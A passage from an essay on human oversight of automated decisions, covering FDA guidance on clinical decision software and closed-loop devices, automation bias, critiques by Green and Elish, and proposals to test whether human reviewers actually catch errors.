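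But the criterion concerns what the manufacturer intends the software to let doctors do, and doctors may not do it. A manufacturer could provide a clear explanation that busy clinicians rarely read. In the experiment with nursing students and nurses, participants followed an AI's wrong predictions even when the AI's own notes did not support them.

### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

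Clinicians also need time to review an explanation, and software for time-critical decisions may not give them enough. FDA's 2022 guidance treated urgency as a reason software failed the third criterion. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the agency has now moved urgency to the fourth. The National Law Review reports that FDA will also consider how automated the software is, and that at least one passage of the revised guidance still ties urgency to the third criterion, perhaps by mistake.

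The law firm Covington thinks the agency's overall approach hasn't changed. But the new position makes more sense, because urgent advice is still advice, and its problem is that nobody has time to check it.

The FDA still doesn't define "time-critical", but it gives a useful example. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure can avoid device regulation in practice. If it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the agency will regulate it as a device. But a doctor who receives such a prediction might have an hour to read the patient's file or might need to start treatment immediately, so the 24-hour window doesn't measure the time available for review. A clearer rule would compare the time needed for a review with the time before treatment has to begin.

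The January 2026 guidance also relaxed FDA's position on software that offers only one recommendation. FDA still says that a specific output or directive fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. This would cover, for example, software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. If the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, FDA would regulate it.

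This change allows more software at level 4 on the ten-level scale of automation, which suggests one option, as well as level 3, which offers a few. The change is reasonable, because a list of bad alternatives would only waste a doctor's time. But the takeover experiments suggest that people may cope worse with failures when software chooses an action for them. The manufacturer must also judge in advance when only one option is appropriate, and it could be wrong about an unusual patient.

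### Medical devices that measure and treat

Devices that act get no such exemption. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers closed-loop devices that treat patients. Examples include insulin pumps, ventilators that adjust oxygen, and systems that change a drug's flow in response to blood pressure.

Urgency can be a reason to use a closed-loop device. FDA says one possible benefit of these devices is that they can treat a patient safely when time constraints make manual control unsuitable. This is consistent with its suspicion of urgent advice. Exempt software relies on a clinician to check each recommendation, so a lack of time undermines the case for the exemption. The manufacturer of a closed-loop device instead has to show FDA that the device itself is acceptably safe.

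RAPS's regulatory affairs textbook *Artificial Intelligence* goes further and suggests that a robot for eye surgery may need to operate without a human in the loop, because the surgeon's awareness and ability to decide are too limited at the moment of action. People would then oversee the robot by reviewing its results for individual patients and groups of patients.

FDA names automation bias as a hazard of closed-loop devices, along with flawed algorithms and a lack of transparency about what the device is doing. Its final guidance has sections on testing how people use the device and on training them. According to FDA Law Blog's *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, the 2021 draft recommended that trainees experience complacency and automation bias for themselves and practise responding when the automation fails. The draft also recommended testing in real clinical settings, because the mistakes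 people make with automation can be hard to predict.

So FDA's advice is stricter about human performance for devices that act than for exempt software that advises, even though the exempt software depends on a clinician to catch every error. Both guidance documents are non-binding. The one on closed-loop devices gives no specific recommendations for machine learning, and FDA instead asks manufacturers who use it to discuss their design and test plans with the agency.

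### Do oversight rules protect people or systems?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies and found two basic problems. First, people generally can't do the job the policies give them, because they defer to bad advice or override good advice. Second, the policies still make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer any doubt about a system by pointing to the person who checks it. Green argues that this also shifts responsibility from the officials and companies who chose the algorithm to the staff who use it.

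The first claim is too broad if it covers every reviewer. Physicians in the simulated intensive care unit rejected most of an AI's unsafe advice, while the testers of Anthropic's coding agent approved most of the dangerous commands. But both groups would satisfy a rule that requires only "a human", which supports Green's wider point.

The second claim is harder to test, because we rarely know whether an agency would have rejected a system without a human reviewer. FDA's exemption for advisory software is the closest to a clear case, although it falls outside the government algorithms that Green writes about. The law exempts this software from device regulation partly on the grounds that clinicians can review its recommendations. If they can't do so in practice, the exemption allows software that nobody has checked adequately.

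Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that after an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, though the automation had left them in a confusing situation that they had little practice in handling.

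The GDPR places its duties on the organisation that controls the data, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that people can oversee. But the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter. Suppose a bank requires analysts to read the customer's file before confirming a refusal, but sets targets that leave them 20 seconds per case. Almost every analyst would break the rule, and the bank could blame whichever one confirmed a refusal that caused a scandal.

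### The case for a responsible person

The best reply to both critics is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Requiring a human overseer provides someone who can refuse to go along with the system, explain the result and answer for it. OQ needed such a person when SCHUFA would not explain her score. Customers can also try to persuade a person who has the power to change the outcome. Having to answer for mistakes can also make reviewers more careful, as it did the students in the flight simulator.

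This reply is persuasive when the person can do these things. Refusing takes time and authority, and explaining takes information that may belong to another company. If a person can do neither, holding them to account is unfair and gives the public little protection. The organisation that set the pace or withheld the information should then answer for the result. Elish's argument is therefore a good reason to match responsibility to control, but it does not require us to abandon human oversight.

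### Does any rule require proof that reviewers catch errors?

None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Article 22 gives people access to human intervention but sets no measure of how well it works. After the SCHUFA judgment, records of how staff use a score could help show whether the score counts as a decision, but the Court did not set a threshold or require a test.

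The AI Act comes closer, because it requires oversight to be effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that ordinary compliance tests can't easily check this. An inspector can press a stop button to see whether it works, but has to observe people at work to learn whether they would press it in time. Manheim and Homewood also object that the Act treats oversight as effective without offering evidence, and leaves standards bodies to work out what effective oversight means. Those bodies could require tests of human performance, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require them.

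The exemption for advisory medical software depends on whether clinicians can review a recommendation, but nobody is required to measure how often they catch a wrong one. The guidance on closed-loop devices comes closest to such a measurement, since it recommends testing the device with its users. But that testing concerns safe use in general, and passing it would not establish how many of the device's errors a nurse on a busy ward would notice.

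Regulators have some reason not to set a single pass mark for human reviewers. A reviewer who catches half of all errors may be very useful if nothing else would catch them, but almost useless if each error could kill someone. Reviewers' results also change with workload, so a score from a quiet test room could be misleading. A high pass mark might even encourage reviewers to reject anything that looks slightly doubtful.

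Regulators could still require organisations to measure how well their own reviewers catch errors. Green proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they should have to show that it is appropriate and that any human oversight works. A bank, for example, could plant 30 wrong recommendations among its analysts' normal cases. Reviewing them would take an hour at two minutes each. If the analysts caught all 30, we could be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 10% of errors like those. If they caught only seven, the bank should not be able to cite their approval as its main safeguard, even if its manual says they can reject recommendations.
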